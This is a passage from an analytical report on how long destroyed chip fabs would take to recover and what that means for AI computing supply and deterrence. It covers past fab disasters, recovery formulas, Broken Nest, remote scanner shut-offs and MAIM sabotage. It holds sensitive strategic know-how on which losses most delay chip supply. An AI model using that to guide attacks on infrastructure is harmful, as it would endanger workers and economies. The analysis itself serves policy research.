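AKM's decision not to rebuild is probably a poor guide to what the owner of a leading-edge fab would do. AKM's plant did not make advanced chips, and AKM could buy production elsewhere. Evertiq's *Renesas steps up and lends capacity to AKM after the fire* reports that Renesas lent it capacity soon after the fire. The reference fab would lose about $2 billion of wafer sales a month at $20,000 a wafer, so its owner would have a strong reason to rebuild, though perhaps not in the same place.

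Moving production elsewhere was slow even for AKM's older chips. Strata-gee expected some AKM audio converters, made by other Japanese fabs, to ship in the third quarter of 2022, almost two years after the fire. Naka was better placed, since Renesas could technically make about two-thirds of the plant's products in other factories. Far fewer factories could take over production from a fab that uses the newest process.

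### Repeated strikes on a Russian plant

Deliberate attacks on chip plants are rare. The best-documented series is at Kremniy El, a military chip plant in Bryansk, Russia, though most of the evidence comes from statements by the two sides in the war. RBC-Ukraine's *Kremniy El plant ceases operations in Russia* (2024) lists attacks in August 2023, September 2023 and June 2024, and reports that another in October 2024 stopped production. The plant's director said he was having trouble buying spare parts for its equipment and power supply.

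The plant announced another halt on 24 January 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025). To halt again, it must have restarted at least some production within about three months of the October attack. Neither side has published when production restarted or how much output the plant recovered.

Another strike followed on 10 March 2026. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Six killed and 42 injured in Ukrainian missile strike on Russian city* (2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that it damaged production facilities. RBC-Ukraine's *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months* (2026) reports the Ukrainian military's estimate that output would stop for six months. The estimate and most of the evidence for it come from the attacker. Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed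 production after strike* relies on agents of a partisan group.

Ukraine attacked the plant again on 7 July, before the six months had passed (24 Канал, *Горит ВПК России*, 2026). The plant may have resumed production by then or may still have been under repair. Either way, its recovery time after the March attack is no longer a clean measurement.

### The cases side by side

The times in the table run from the day of the disaster.

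| Fab and date | What it lost | Tools replaced | Restart | Former level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Calibration, some wafers | No EUV scanners | Within hours | 3 days |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, July 2026 | Calibration | None reported | Within 6 days | 6 days |
| Renesas, Naka, February 2021 | No major damage reported | None reported | 3 days | 8 days |
| Sony, Kumamoto, July 2026 | No major damage reported | None reported | 7 days | Within 24 days |
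| Toshiba, Kaga, January 2024 | Ducts, furnace parts | Parts only | Not published | 35 days |
| Toshiba, Oita, January 2022 | Furnace parts | Parts only | Not published | 36 days |
| Renesas, Kawashiri, April 2016 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Over a month |
| Toshiba, Iwate, March 2011 | Ceilings, ducts, many damaged tools | Not published | Not published | 80 days, without the old line |
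| SK Hynix, Wuxi, September 2013 | One of two clean rooms | Not published | 3 days | 2 to 3 months (forecast) |
| Renesas, Naka, March 2021 | 23 tools, part of the clean room | 19 | 29 days | 97 days |
| Sony, Kumamoto, April 2016 | Part of the clean room | Not published | 5 weeks | 3.5 months |
| Renesas, Naka, March 2011 | Widespread damage | Not published | 82 days | Over 6 months (forecast) |
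| AKM, Nobeoka, October 2020 | Nearly everything | None | Never, as far as is known | No decision after 16 months |
| Kremniy El, 2023 to 2026 | Repeated damage | Not published | Not published | Not published |

If the tools survive, recovery takes as long as engineers need to inspect and adjust them, and most of those engineers are already on site or a short flight away. If the fab has to repair its clean room or wait for parts, recovery usually takes one to four months. If the building is ruined, the owner has to clear the site and decide what to do with it before starting construction, which can take years.

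Most of the times in the table refer to wafer starts or operating rates. Few of the companies say when yield recovered, so output of good chips may have taken somewhat longer to return.

Among past losses with published tool counts, none falls between Naka's loss of about 4% of its tools and AKM's loss of nearly everything. The reference case, in which all the tools are gone but the building may stand, lies in that gap. Scaling up from Naka gives unrealistic results. If 23 tools took 97 days, replacing 1,330 at the same rate would take more than 15 years, and it is just as unrealistic to assume that any number of tools would take 97 days. The wait depends on how much of the world's tool output the owner needs, so the calculation from delivery rates is still the better guide. The past cases mainly set a lower limit, since a fab that has lost every tool should take longer to recover than Naka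 did in 2011, when it still had many tools it could repair.

The cases are more useful for judging an owner's first forecast. After the February 2021 earthquake, Renesas expected Naka to recover in about a week, and it did. After the fire a month later, Renesas met its target of restarting within a month, but reached full capacity on 24 June instead of at the end of May, so the recovery took a third longer than planned. AKM's forecast of six months was far too short. Forecasts can also be too long. In 2011 Naka restarted a month earlier than Renesas had first announced. Still, an analyst should distrust a forecast made before anyone has inspected the tools, especially if the building is damaged, because the number of affected machines may rise, as it did after the Naka fire, when it doubled in 11 days.

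### Where the comparison fails

No fab that uses EUV has been destroyed, so none of these cases tests the longest waits in the estimate, which are for ASML's scanners and Zeiss's mirrors. The fires at ASML's Berlin plant and at one of its suppliers damaged parts production, not a chipmaker's scanners. The Taiwan earthquake shows how quickly TSMC can restart working EUV scanners, but not how long it would take to replace them.

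Older fabs could also replace many of their lost tools second-hand, but there is no second-hand market for EUV scanners.

Companies hit by accidents also got a lot of help. Carmakers, toolmakers and builders sent people to Naka because its chips mattered to them and their own sites were mostly unharmed. The 1,600 outside workers who came each day in 2021 went to a safe site. Fewer might come after an attack, so recovery could be slower than from an accident that destroyed the same equipment.

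The other difference is that an attacker can deliberately hit a fab again after it is repaired. Ukraine attacked Kremniy El at least seven times between August 2023 and July 2026, about once every six months. A fab that needs two years to re-equip could never recover if it were attacked that often. Its owner might not even start, because each new scanner would cost $200 million and go into a building that had already been attacked. ASML's other customers would also have less reason to give up their places in the queue for machines that might soon be destroyed. The estimate and the recovery times in the table all assume that the damage happens once.

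## Putting the steps together into a recovery time and a loss

A fab needs a building, EUV scanners and a full range of other tools before it can restart, and its owner can wait for all three at once. The remaining steps come one after another:

recovery time = longest wait (building, EUV scanners or other tools) + installation and qualification + wafer run + ramp

If the reference fab's building is intact and the fab receives a quarter of every toolmaker's output, the last EUV scanner arrives in month 16, after all the other tools. Installation and qualification take six months, producing the first wafers takes four more, and the ramp takes at least 12, for a total of at least 38 months.

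That is about a year too long, because the formula leaves the fab idle until the last scanner arrives. In practice engineers install the first tools while ASML is still building the last ones. It works better to date the start and the end of the ramp separately:

first good wafers = first complete set of tools + installation and qualification + wafer run

full capacity = the later of:
- last tool + installation and qualification + wafer run
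- first good wafers + shortest possible ramp

A complete set means at least one tool of every type, in a building that can run them. If the reference fab has a complete set by month 4, it produces its first good wafers in month 14. A 12-month ramp from there would end in month 26, which is also when the last scanner starts contributing finished wafers, so the fab is back to full capacity after 26 months.

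### Turning months into lost wafers

During a steady ramp from nothing to full output, a fab loses half of what it would normally have made. So for a linear ramp:

lost wafers = monthly capacity × (months to restart + half the ramp)

If the reference fab takes 18 months to restart and 12 to ramp up, it loses 100,000 × (18 + 6), or 2.4 million wafers. The sum in brackets, 24, is also the month in which the fab reaches half capacity, so an analyst who knows only that date can estimate the loss.

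"Restart" here means the first finished wafers, so the loss already includes the unfinished wafers that were in the building when the damage happened. If you count wafer starts instead, you have to add them. In the example with first good wafers in month 14, the fab starts wafers again in month 10 and loses 1.6 million starts. Adding about 400,000 ruined unfinished wafers gives 2.0 million, the same as the formula.

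The formula understates the loss for large chips, whose yield recovers more slowly. If yield starts the ramp at a fifth of its old level and rises steadily along with wafer starts, the fab loses about 63% of its normal output of good chips during the ramp, instead of 50%. In the same example, this raises the total loss from 20 months of output to almost 22.

### The inputs

Most of the values below come from the earlier steps of the estimate. Times are in months.

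| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's output going to one lost fab | Half | A quarter | A tenth |
| Last of 30 EUV scanners | 8 | 16 | 35 |
| ASML's output going to five lost fabs | All | Half | A quarter |
| Last of 150 EUV scanners | 19 | 35 | 68 |
| First complete set of tools | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Clearing the site of a destroyed building | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Building the new fab | 15 | 20 | 24 |
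| Installation and qualification | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Wafer run | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Shortest ramp | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The date of the first complete set of tools is mostly a judgement. An owner with priority could ask each toolmaker to deliver one machine of every type first, so two to four months seems possible. An owner in the ordinary 2026 queue would wait 12 months for the first tools and perhaps two more to have one of each type. The ramp values are the two ends of TSMC's range for new fabs. The middle case uses the short end because the owner already has a working process.

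### Three cases

In the first case, the reference fab loses all its tools but keeps its building. In the second, it loses the building too. In the third, five such fabs, which together start 500,000 wafers a month, lose a total of 150 EUV scanners but keep their buildings. Each cell gives the low, middle and high results.

| | One fab, intact building | One fab, destroyed building | Five fabs, intact buildings |
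|---|---|---|---|
| First good wafers (month) | 9 / 14 / 27 | 25 / 36 / 55 | 9 / 14 / 27 |
| Half capacity (month) | 15 / 20 / 39 | 31 / 42 / 67 | 18 / 29 / 49 |
| Full capacity (month) | 21 / 26 / 51 | 37 / 48 / 79 | 26 / 45 / 81 |
| Wafers lost (millions) | 1.5 / 2.0 / 3.9 | 3.1 / 4.2 / 6.7 | 8.7 / 14.5 / 25 |

The low and high results assume that everything goes well or everything goes badly, so most real outcomes should fall well inside them.

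At $20,000 a wafer, the middle estimate of lost sales for one fab is about $40 billion if the building is intact and roughly double that if the building is also lost. In the second case, the new clean room is ready in month 26, when all the tools have been waiting for at least ten months. If engineers install ten scanners at a time, the last ten add to output by month 44, and the ramp ends in month 48. The simple formula also gives 48 months (26 + 6 + 4 + 12), because no tool can go in before the building is ready.

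With five fabs, the first good wafers appear as early as with one, but output then rises only as fast as ASML delivers. The simple formula would give 57 months, a year more than the corrected figure. The rise isn't quite linear because ASML's production grows, so the table adds up the loss month by month. The linear formula gives a loss of 14.75 million wafers, which is close enough for most purposes.

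The results for five fabs assume that the owners spread the scanners among all five. Equipping one fab at a time would finish the first sooner, but the last would begin its ramp late and reach full capacity after month 45.

### What would shorten recovery most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Loss | Improvement | Full capacity (month) | Wafers saved |
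|---|---|---|---|
| One fab, intact building | Priority for the other tools instead of the ordinary queue | 36 → 26 | 1.0 million |
| | A quarter of ASML's output instead of a tenth | 45 → 26 | 0.9 million |
| | A ramp of one year instead of two | 38 → 26 | 0.6 million |
| | Half of ASML's output instead of a quarter | No change | None |
| One fab, destroyed building | Clearing the site in 6 months instead of 18 | 60 → 48 | 1.2 million |
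| | Building on a clear plot nearby | 48 → 42 | 0.6 million |
| | Half of ASML's output instead of a tenth | No change | None |
| Five fabs | Half of ASML's output instead of a quarter | 78 → 45 | 8.2 million |
| | All of ASML's output instead of half | 45 → 29 | 4.0 million |
| | Priority for the other tools | No change | 1.6 million |

For a single fab, the ordinary tools deserve about as much attention as the scanners. Getting them early brings the whole ramp forward, while getting the last scanners early helps only at the end. Once the owner has a quarter of ASML's output, a larger share saves no time, because the ramp then takes longer than the deliveries. Governments would therefore waste some of their influence if they used it all on ASML.

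If the building is gone, ASML's queue hardly matters. Even if ASML gave the fab only a tenth of its output, all the scanners would arrive before the fab could use the last of them. Quick permission to clear the site, a spare plot, or a clean room that opens in sections would each help more than a better place in the queue.

The share of ASML's output that goes to the owners of destroyed fabs is the main factor in recovery time only when several fabs are lost. However, replacing the ASML machines in one fab takes as long if its owner gets a tenth of the output as replacing those in five fabs whose owners together get half.

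### The fab's loss and the world's loss

The table counts only the damaged fabs' losses, and the world's losses may be larger. While chipmakers are short of scanners, any scanner sent to a damaged fab is one that another fab doesn't get, so the world stays 30 scanners short until ASML builds 30 more than it had planned.

If extra scanners start to ship in month 18 at 22 a year, as in the earlier example of a surge, the thirtieth ships in month 34 and adds to output from month 44. The shortfall then averages 36 months of output, or 3.6 million wafers, compared with 2.0 million for the fab itself.

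That is probably an upper estimate, because TSMC, at least, is also short of clean rooms. If a new fab isn't ready for its scanners, sending them to a destroyed fab with an intact clean room would reduce the world's chip output little or not at all. The loss would also shrink if demand for chips weakened.

### What happens to AI computing

AI chips already in data centres keep running after the fab that made them is destroyed. Losing the fab therefore slows the growth of the world's computing power before it reduces the total.

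In a simple model, the installed stock of AI computing starts at 100 units and, without the loss, would double every year, to 200 after one year and 400 after two. (The growth rate is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.) If the loss halves the supply of new chips, the stock reaches 150 after one year and 250 after two, which is 38% less than it would have been. Without the loss, the stock would have reached 250 after about 16 months, so the delay is about eight months. If no new chips arrived, the stock would still be 100 after two years, a quarter of its expected size.

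The gap is larger if the stock was growing quickly, because more of the expected total consists of chips that nobody has made yet. Some chips also fail or become too expensive to run, so the stock would slowly shrink without new supply, though owners would probably keep old chips longer than usual. Chiam and colleagues reported that rental prices were still rising for Nvidia's Hopper processors, which were almost two generations old.

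The effect would also take some months to appear, because finished wafers still have to be packaged and assembled, and many buyers hold stocks of chips. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* describes a confidential 2022 McKinsey study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which found that many of the largest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months. That was before the current shortage, and stocks of the newest AI chips may be much smaller now.

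### Who would ration the remaining chips

The chipmaker would be the first to decide which customers lose wafers. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" among customers competing for its 3 nm wafers. TSMC already favours AI companies, whose chips are larger and sell for more. Their orders have also driven most of its growth. If it lost a fab, it would probably protect their supply further by cutting wafers for phones and computers.

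How much that would help depends on how many wafers still go to other products, and that number is falling. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI products would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If a loss removed half of that output and TSMC gave the rest to AI, the supply of AI chips would fall by about 17% at the 2026 share and 42% at the 2027 share.

The reference fab, which starts 1.2 million wafers a year, is large enough to cause a loss of that size. Smartphones account for 437,000 wafer starts, which is at most about 40% of TSMC's 3 nm total for 2026. That total is therefore at least about 1.1 million, and higher if computer processors take up much of the 40%.

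AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, so memory makers' decisions would matter too. The same team estimates that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory. But high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the freed wafers would cover only about a quarter of that demand. Memory makers would also have to give up sales of ordinary memory, which now earns similar or better margins.

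If the shortage were severe, governments would probably take over some of these decisions. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which American officials and company representatives responded to an imagined Chinese quarantine of Taiwan. The industry players opposed government interference when chips kept flowing, but in a scenario where Taiwan's chip output fell to zero, they wanted the government to decide who got the remaining supply. The RAND team noted that the United States had seen nothing like this since the Second World War.

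An exercise with only three decision points can't predict what companies would do, but the change of mind is plausible. A company that expects to lose the bidding has good reason to prefer rationing. AI companies can outbid most other buyers, so carmakers, hospitals and defence contractors would be the most likely to ask for it. A government could ration chips made or sold within its own territory, but it would need an agreement with Taiwan or Korea to direct what fabs there make.

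### Published replacement times

The best-known figure comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consulting firm BCG and the American trade association SIA. They estimate that replacing Taiwan's foundries, which make chips that other companies design, would take at least three years and $350 billion. This assumes that Taiwan permanently loses all its foundries, including the many that make older chips. The period ends when the rest of the world has built enough capacity to replace them. That is closest to this report's full-capacity milestone, although BCG and SIA don't say whether their figure includes the ramp.

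The three-year estimate is a minimum, though people often leave that word out. If two-thirds of the $350 billion went on equipment, that would be about $233 billion, or 1.4 years of world equipment sales at SEMI's forecast for 2026. To finish in three years, the builders would need almost half of everything the toolmakers sold in that time, and more if prices have risen since 2021. The five-fab case also assumes that the builders get half of ASML's output, and it takes 45 months to reach full capacity.

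Martin and colleagues estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build and equip enough fabs to offset the loss of Taiwan's production. They called their assumptions about tools, permits and workers optimistic and didn't show the calculation. They finished the research in August 2022, before the current rush for scanners. In their scenario, Taiwan's fabs are undamaged but stop because a Chinese quarantine restricts the island's fuel, so they might resume within weeks or months if the quarantine ended. The estimate is therefore the time needed to replace Taiwan's production elsewhere, not to repair its fabs.

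In the Economist Intelligence Unit's worst case, reported by Taipei Times, Taiwan's chip plants would be completely destroyed, and South Korea and Japan would be the obvious places to build new ones. The unit expected this to take years but did not say how many.

Other claims of "three years" don't say how many tools or buildings would be lost. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* quotes Scott Huang, a researcher at the bureau that runs Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park, as saying that if a single strike hit a key manufacturing centre there, nobody would probably be able to buy a new iPhone for three years. That happens to match the middle estimate for first good wafers from one fab with a destroyed building. With an intact building, the same milestone takes 14 months.

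The claim also assumes that no other fab could make the chips. TSMC already makes chips for Apple in Arizona, though not on its newest process, so old iPhone models would be easier to keep in production than new ones.

Replacing one fab would take far less than ten years in all three cases. The five-fab loss would take ten years or more to replace, as people sometimes say of Taiwan's fabs, if the victims received only about 15% of ASML's output and ASML stopped expanding after 2028. Much longer estimates are usually for something other than replacing lost fabs. The same article gives an estimate of at least 20 years for the United States to become independent of Taiwan and China in chipmaking, which involves building a whole industry and its workforce.

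### Published estimates of economic cost

Most estimates of the economic damage are for a war or blockade, and few include how long the fabs would take to recover. Insurance Journal (2026) reports the most detailed estimate, by Bloomberg Economics. In June, TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026) reported a later Bloomberg estimate that focused on Europe. Hudson Institute cites a study for the US-Taiwan Business Council.

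| Source of the estimate | Loss assumed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in Insurance Journal | US-China war over Taiwan | $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP, in the first year |
| Bloomberg, in TechNews | US-China war over Taiwan | More than 8% of world GDP; about $2 trillion for the EU in the first year |
| McKinsey, in Mickle | No chips from Taiwan | 11% of US output ($2.5 trillion) and 16% of China's ($2.8 trillion) |
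| Business Council, in Hudson Institute | Significant disruption to Taiwan's chip industry | Up to $1.6 trillion, about 8% of US GDP |
| Lien Hsien-ming, in Tom's Hardware | Disruption after a strike on Hsinchu | 6% to 10% of world GDP |
| BCG and SIA | One year without Taiwan's foundries | $490 billion in sales for device makers |

Bloomberg's $10.6 trillion includes much more than the cost of losing the chips. In its scenario, the war also stops all trade between the United States and China, closes shipping routes and shocks financial markets. Subtracting these other losses wouldn't give the cost of losing the chips, because for each industry the model counts only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock. Bloomberg also assumes the war lasts a year, to make the estimate comparable with its other reports, although it thinks a few months is plausible.

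The loss estimate assumes that every chip is essential, so factories cut output in proportion to their chip supply. Stocks and substitutes would reduce the loss, but it would be larger if every industry that uses chips stopped completely. Bloomberg estimates that in this case a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP.

McKinsey's estimate covers only the loss of chips, yet it is higher than Bloomberg's estimate for a whole war, which is a loss of 6.6% of GDP for the United States and 11% for China. The two estimates differ mainly in how far a chip shortage spreads through the economy, and a more accurate recovery time wouldn't resolve that difference. The Business Council's figure is even less precise, because it is the amount of GDP that a disruption "could affect", which wouldn't necessarily all be lost.

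The BCG and SIA figure is the easiest to scale to a single fab. In their scenario, Taiwan's foundries lose $42 billion in revenue and device makers lose about 12 times as much. The same ratio applied to the reference fab's $40 billion of lost wafer sales gives roughly $470 billion in lost device sales over about two years. That is probably too high, because the ratio is an average that includes cheap chips in expensive products, and a 3 nm wafer costs far more than the average one. Lost sales are also larger than lost GDP, since they include the value of parts the device makers would have bought.

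Multiplying any of the annual figures by the recovery time would probably overstate the loss. The second year of a shortage should cost less than the first, because financial panic fades and companies redesign products and find other suppliers. But the five-fab case is still at half capacity in month 29, so a first-year estimate would leave out a large part of the damage.

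## Judging what the recovery time means for deterrence

A long recovery makes the loss of a fab more damaging, but it can make an attack more or less tempting depending on the attacker's aim. A saboteur who wants to slow a rival gains more if the rival's fab stays shut for longer, while an invader who wants to use the fab gains less if it can't get the machines running again.

In the simplest model of deterrence, an attacker goes ahead if:

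chance of success × value of success > cost of attacking + expected penalty

Deterrence by denial reduces the left side by making the attack likely to fail or its results hardly worth having. Deterrence by punishment increases the right side by threatening penalties that follow even if the attack succeeds. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives arming an ally to resist an invasion as an example of denial, and threatening to impose sanctions after the invasion as an example of punishment.

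| What the attacker wants | Whose recovery time matters | Effect of a slow recovery |
|---|---|---|
| To delay a rival | The fab owner's | The attack achieves more |
| To take over the fab | The attacker's own | The attack achieves less |
| Something else, such as territory | That of all the fab's customers, including the attacker | The attack costs more |

### The Broken Nest proposal

The best-known plan to use a fab's destruction as a deterrent is in McKinney and Harris's *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal. They argue that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. If the prospect of defeat no longer deters China, they say, Taiwan and the United States should ensure that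 conquest would do China more harm than good.

The central proposal in "Broken Nest", by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, is a threat to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invades Taiwan. When the paper was published in 2021, TSMC was China's most important chip supplier, and China made only 6% of the chips it used. McKinney and Harris expected the economic damage to last for years after the fighting ended. To make the threat believable, they suggested an automatic mechanism that an invasion would trigger, and plans to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers. In a podcast about the paper, McKinney explained that physical capital can be rebuilt with time, but that rebuilding it depends above all on skilled people.

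They don't expect this threat to be enough by itself, so the plan also includes preparations for armed resistance, threats against China's own chip plants, sanctions by American allies, and possibly American approval for Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons. In return, Washington would assure Beijing that it doesn't support Taiwanese independence. They cite Sweden as a precedent, which threatened to destroy its iron mines during the Second World War to deter a German invasion.

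McKinney and Harris classify this as punishment because it wouldn't stop an invasion from succeeding. It also works partly as denial, because the invader wouldn't get a working chip industry. Its strength as punishment depends on how long China would go without Taiwan's chips, and its strength as denial depends on how long an occupier would need to restart the fabs.

The expectation that the damage would last for years is reasonable. Five fabs with intact buildings would take almost four years to recover in the middle case, even if they received half of ASML's output. McKinney's claim that the costs would fall mainly on China is weaker. McKinsey estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cost China $2.8 trillion and the United States $2.5 trillion. China would lose a larger share of its economy, but carrying out the threat would also do enormous harm to Taiwan's friends, and most of all to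 Taiwan.

That makes it hard to believe that Taiwan would carry it out. In May 2023 the American congressman Seth Moulton mentioned blowing up TSMC as one of the ideas under debate in Washington. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that the armed forces wouldn't tolerate anyone destroying the island's facilities. An automatic mechanism would avoid the need for a decision during a war, but Taiwan's government would still have to agree to install it in peacetime.

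### Objections to the proposal

Eric Chan of the US Air Force wrote a reply to the article. Cliff (2022), a China specialist at the War College, summarised the reply in a second podcast on the proposal. Chan mainly objects that a war over Taiwan would already do so much damage to China's economy that losing the chip industry would add little. He also doubts that the prospect of an insurgency would worry a government with decades of experience in crushing resistance. He thinks the United States should instead show that it could destroy the invasion force and then the rest of China's military.

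Cliff agrees with Chan about the chips. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone are worth more than $600 billion a year, and a war would probably end them. He adds that Taiwan's value to Beijing is almost entirely symbolic, so outsiders can't calculate how much China's leaders would sacrifice for it. But he finds Chan's alternative dangerously escalatory, and he doesn't accept that China can already conquer the island. He would concentrate on defeating an invasion, though he thinks anything that would increase China's losses helps.

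Chan and Cliff probably underestimate how much China would lose without the chips. McKinsey's figure for that loss is more than four times the value of those exports. Their objection is more persuasive about how much demolition would add to the effects of a war, which would probably stop Taiwan's fabs anyway by cutting off power, shipping or foreign parts. Destroying the fabs would mainly keep them shut for longer. If Taiwan kept control of the island, undamaged fabs might restart within weeks or months, while destroyed ones would need years. If China took the island and foreign suppliers refused to help, even undamaged fabs could not keep making advanced chips for long.

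Taiwan's government has made a similar argument. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, told legislators that there was no need to destroy TSMC's fabs because TSMC couldn't continue production without foreign components and equipment such as ASML's scanners. On this view, an invader couldn't keep the fabs running even if it captured them intact, and destroying them would mostly hurt Taiwan and its customers.

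Chen's argument is weakest in assuming that foreign suppliers would keep refusing to supply captured fabs. BCG and SIA estimate that a year without Taiwan's foundries would cost $490 billion in lost device sales, so governments would face heavy pressure to let ASML and others supply the new owner. An invader might expect governments to give in within a year or two. McKinney and Harris's threat to destroy the fabs is harder to wait out, because a destroyed fab would need years of work even after sanctions ended. The threat would therefore matter most to an invader that expected the embargo to collapse.

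### Switching scanners off remotely

A remote shut-off could deny the fabs to an occupier without destroying them. *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that ASML and TSMC had ways to do this. A longer version of the same Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2024) adds that ASML reassured Dutch officials that it could shut down EUV scanners remotely, and that the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion.

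All of this comes from anonymous sources. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and nobody has publicly demonstrated such a shut-off. The report doesn't address whether an occupier with time and skilled engineers could reverse the shut-off, and it covers only EUV scanners, so the immersion machines that print most of a chip's layers might still run. The closest public confirmation came from Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who told CNN that a military invasion would make the company's factories "non-operable".

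The shut-off may matter less than maintenance. The same sources said EUV scanners quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, but didn't say how quickly. TSMC does some of the routine maintenance itself, so an occupier might keep the scanners running for a while if it had the engineers and a stock of parts. This is another reason it matters whether the engineers leave.

If it works as described, a remote shut-off is a more believable threat than demolition because carrying it out would do the owner much less harm. A false alarm might stop production for days or weeks instead of years, and if the invasion failed, the owner would still have its scanners. The limited damage also makes it a weak punishment. The invader would lose the use of the fabs only while ASML withheld its help, and the world could get them back by making a deal.

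### Sabotage between AI rivals

The other main argument about sabotage and deterrence concerns advanced AI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers wouldn't let a rival build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. A state that had it alone might dominate the others or lose control of the AI, so each power would threaten to sabotage its rivals' most dangerous projects. The three called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

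The threatened attacks range from covert sabotage to open strikes. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that one clear trigger would be a huge fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without human help. They also think a powerful state could cut off the fragile supply of advanced AI chips "for months or years". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists destroying AI chip supply chains among the most extreme steps in such a conflict.

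MAIM is mainly a form of deterrence by denial, since the sabotage is meant to stop the project rather than punish the state behind it. Most of its critics doubt that sabotage could stop a project. Abecassis argues that it would only cause a delay, which may not deter a state that expects to win or lose everything. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the two sides repeatedly sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but never halted it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a state can rebuild its data centres or move its work elsewhere, and that fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur.

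Other objections concern escalation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues at RAND expect that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became hard to sabotage covertly, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, making the standoff dangerously unstable.

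Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their framework. They say MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because it would make the rival spend money on protection, reveal its intentions and perhaps negotiate. They hope it would delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

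### How much delay the loss of a fab causes

The recovery times can test part of this argument. "Months or years" is a fair description of how long a destroyed fab would be out of action, since the reference fab would need 14 months to make its first good wafers and 26 to recover fully. The delay to AI development would be much shorter, because the chips already in data centres keep working. It depends on how quickly growth makes up the shortfall:

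delay in months = 12 × ln(expected computing power ÷ actual computing power) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

In the earlier model, where computing power doubles every year, halving the supply of new chips for two years left 250 units instead of 400. The formula gives the same delay of about eight months.

But AI also improves through better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a trend in which the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Combined with hardware that doubles every year, this gives a growth factor of 6, and the same chip shortage causes a delay of only about three months.

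| Cut in new AI chips, lasting two years | Delay from hardware alone | Delay if algorithms keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 2 months | 1 month |
| 42% | 7 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 3 months |
| 100% | 24 months | 9 months |

The first two rows show the cuts to expect if TSMC lost half of its 3 nm output and served AI customers first, given its 2026 and 2027 product mixes. The true delay is probably between the two columns, because researchers need chips for the experiments that improve algorithms. For a single fab, even the second column may be too high, since output would start to return in the second year.

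Whether a delay of a few months matters depends on how close the rivals are. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between the United States and China, starting with one country six months behind the other. A three-month delay to the leader would halve that gap, and a nine-month delay would more than close it. In the model, a pause between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage. Losing one fab would cause a shorter delay than that if algorithms kept improving, though the threshold comes from one calibration of a model about voluntary agreements.

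The hardware delay also shrinks once supply recovers. If supply returns to its expected path after two years at half its normal level, then a year later the stock is 650 units instead of 800, and the delay has fallen from eight months to less than four. Halting growth for years would require stopping nearly all new chips, or attacking again each time the fabs recovered. Ukraine has done something like repeated attacks at Russia's Kremniy El plant, but the two countries were already at war.

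Destroying a fab would also come too late to stop a project that already had its chips, and finished wafers and buyers' stocks would keep new chips arriving for some months. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the dangerous stage, when AI systems design their successors, to take months to years, so a state that waited for that stage before destroying a fab might not change the outcome. The delay fits better with Abecassis's alternative, which would draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that chips and data centres are poor signs of a rival's progress.

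Losing a fab would be a severe punishment. The fab would lose about $40 billion in wafer sales, and its customers would lose several times that. The threat against a fab would therefore deter mainly through cost and only secondarily through delay. Abecassis considers punishment the more dangerous form of deterrence because it is more likely to escalate. Many countries that had no part in the AI rivalry would also bear the cost.

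### Countries that can't buy replacements

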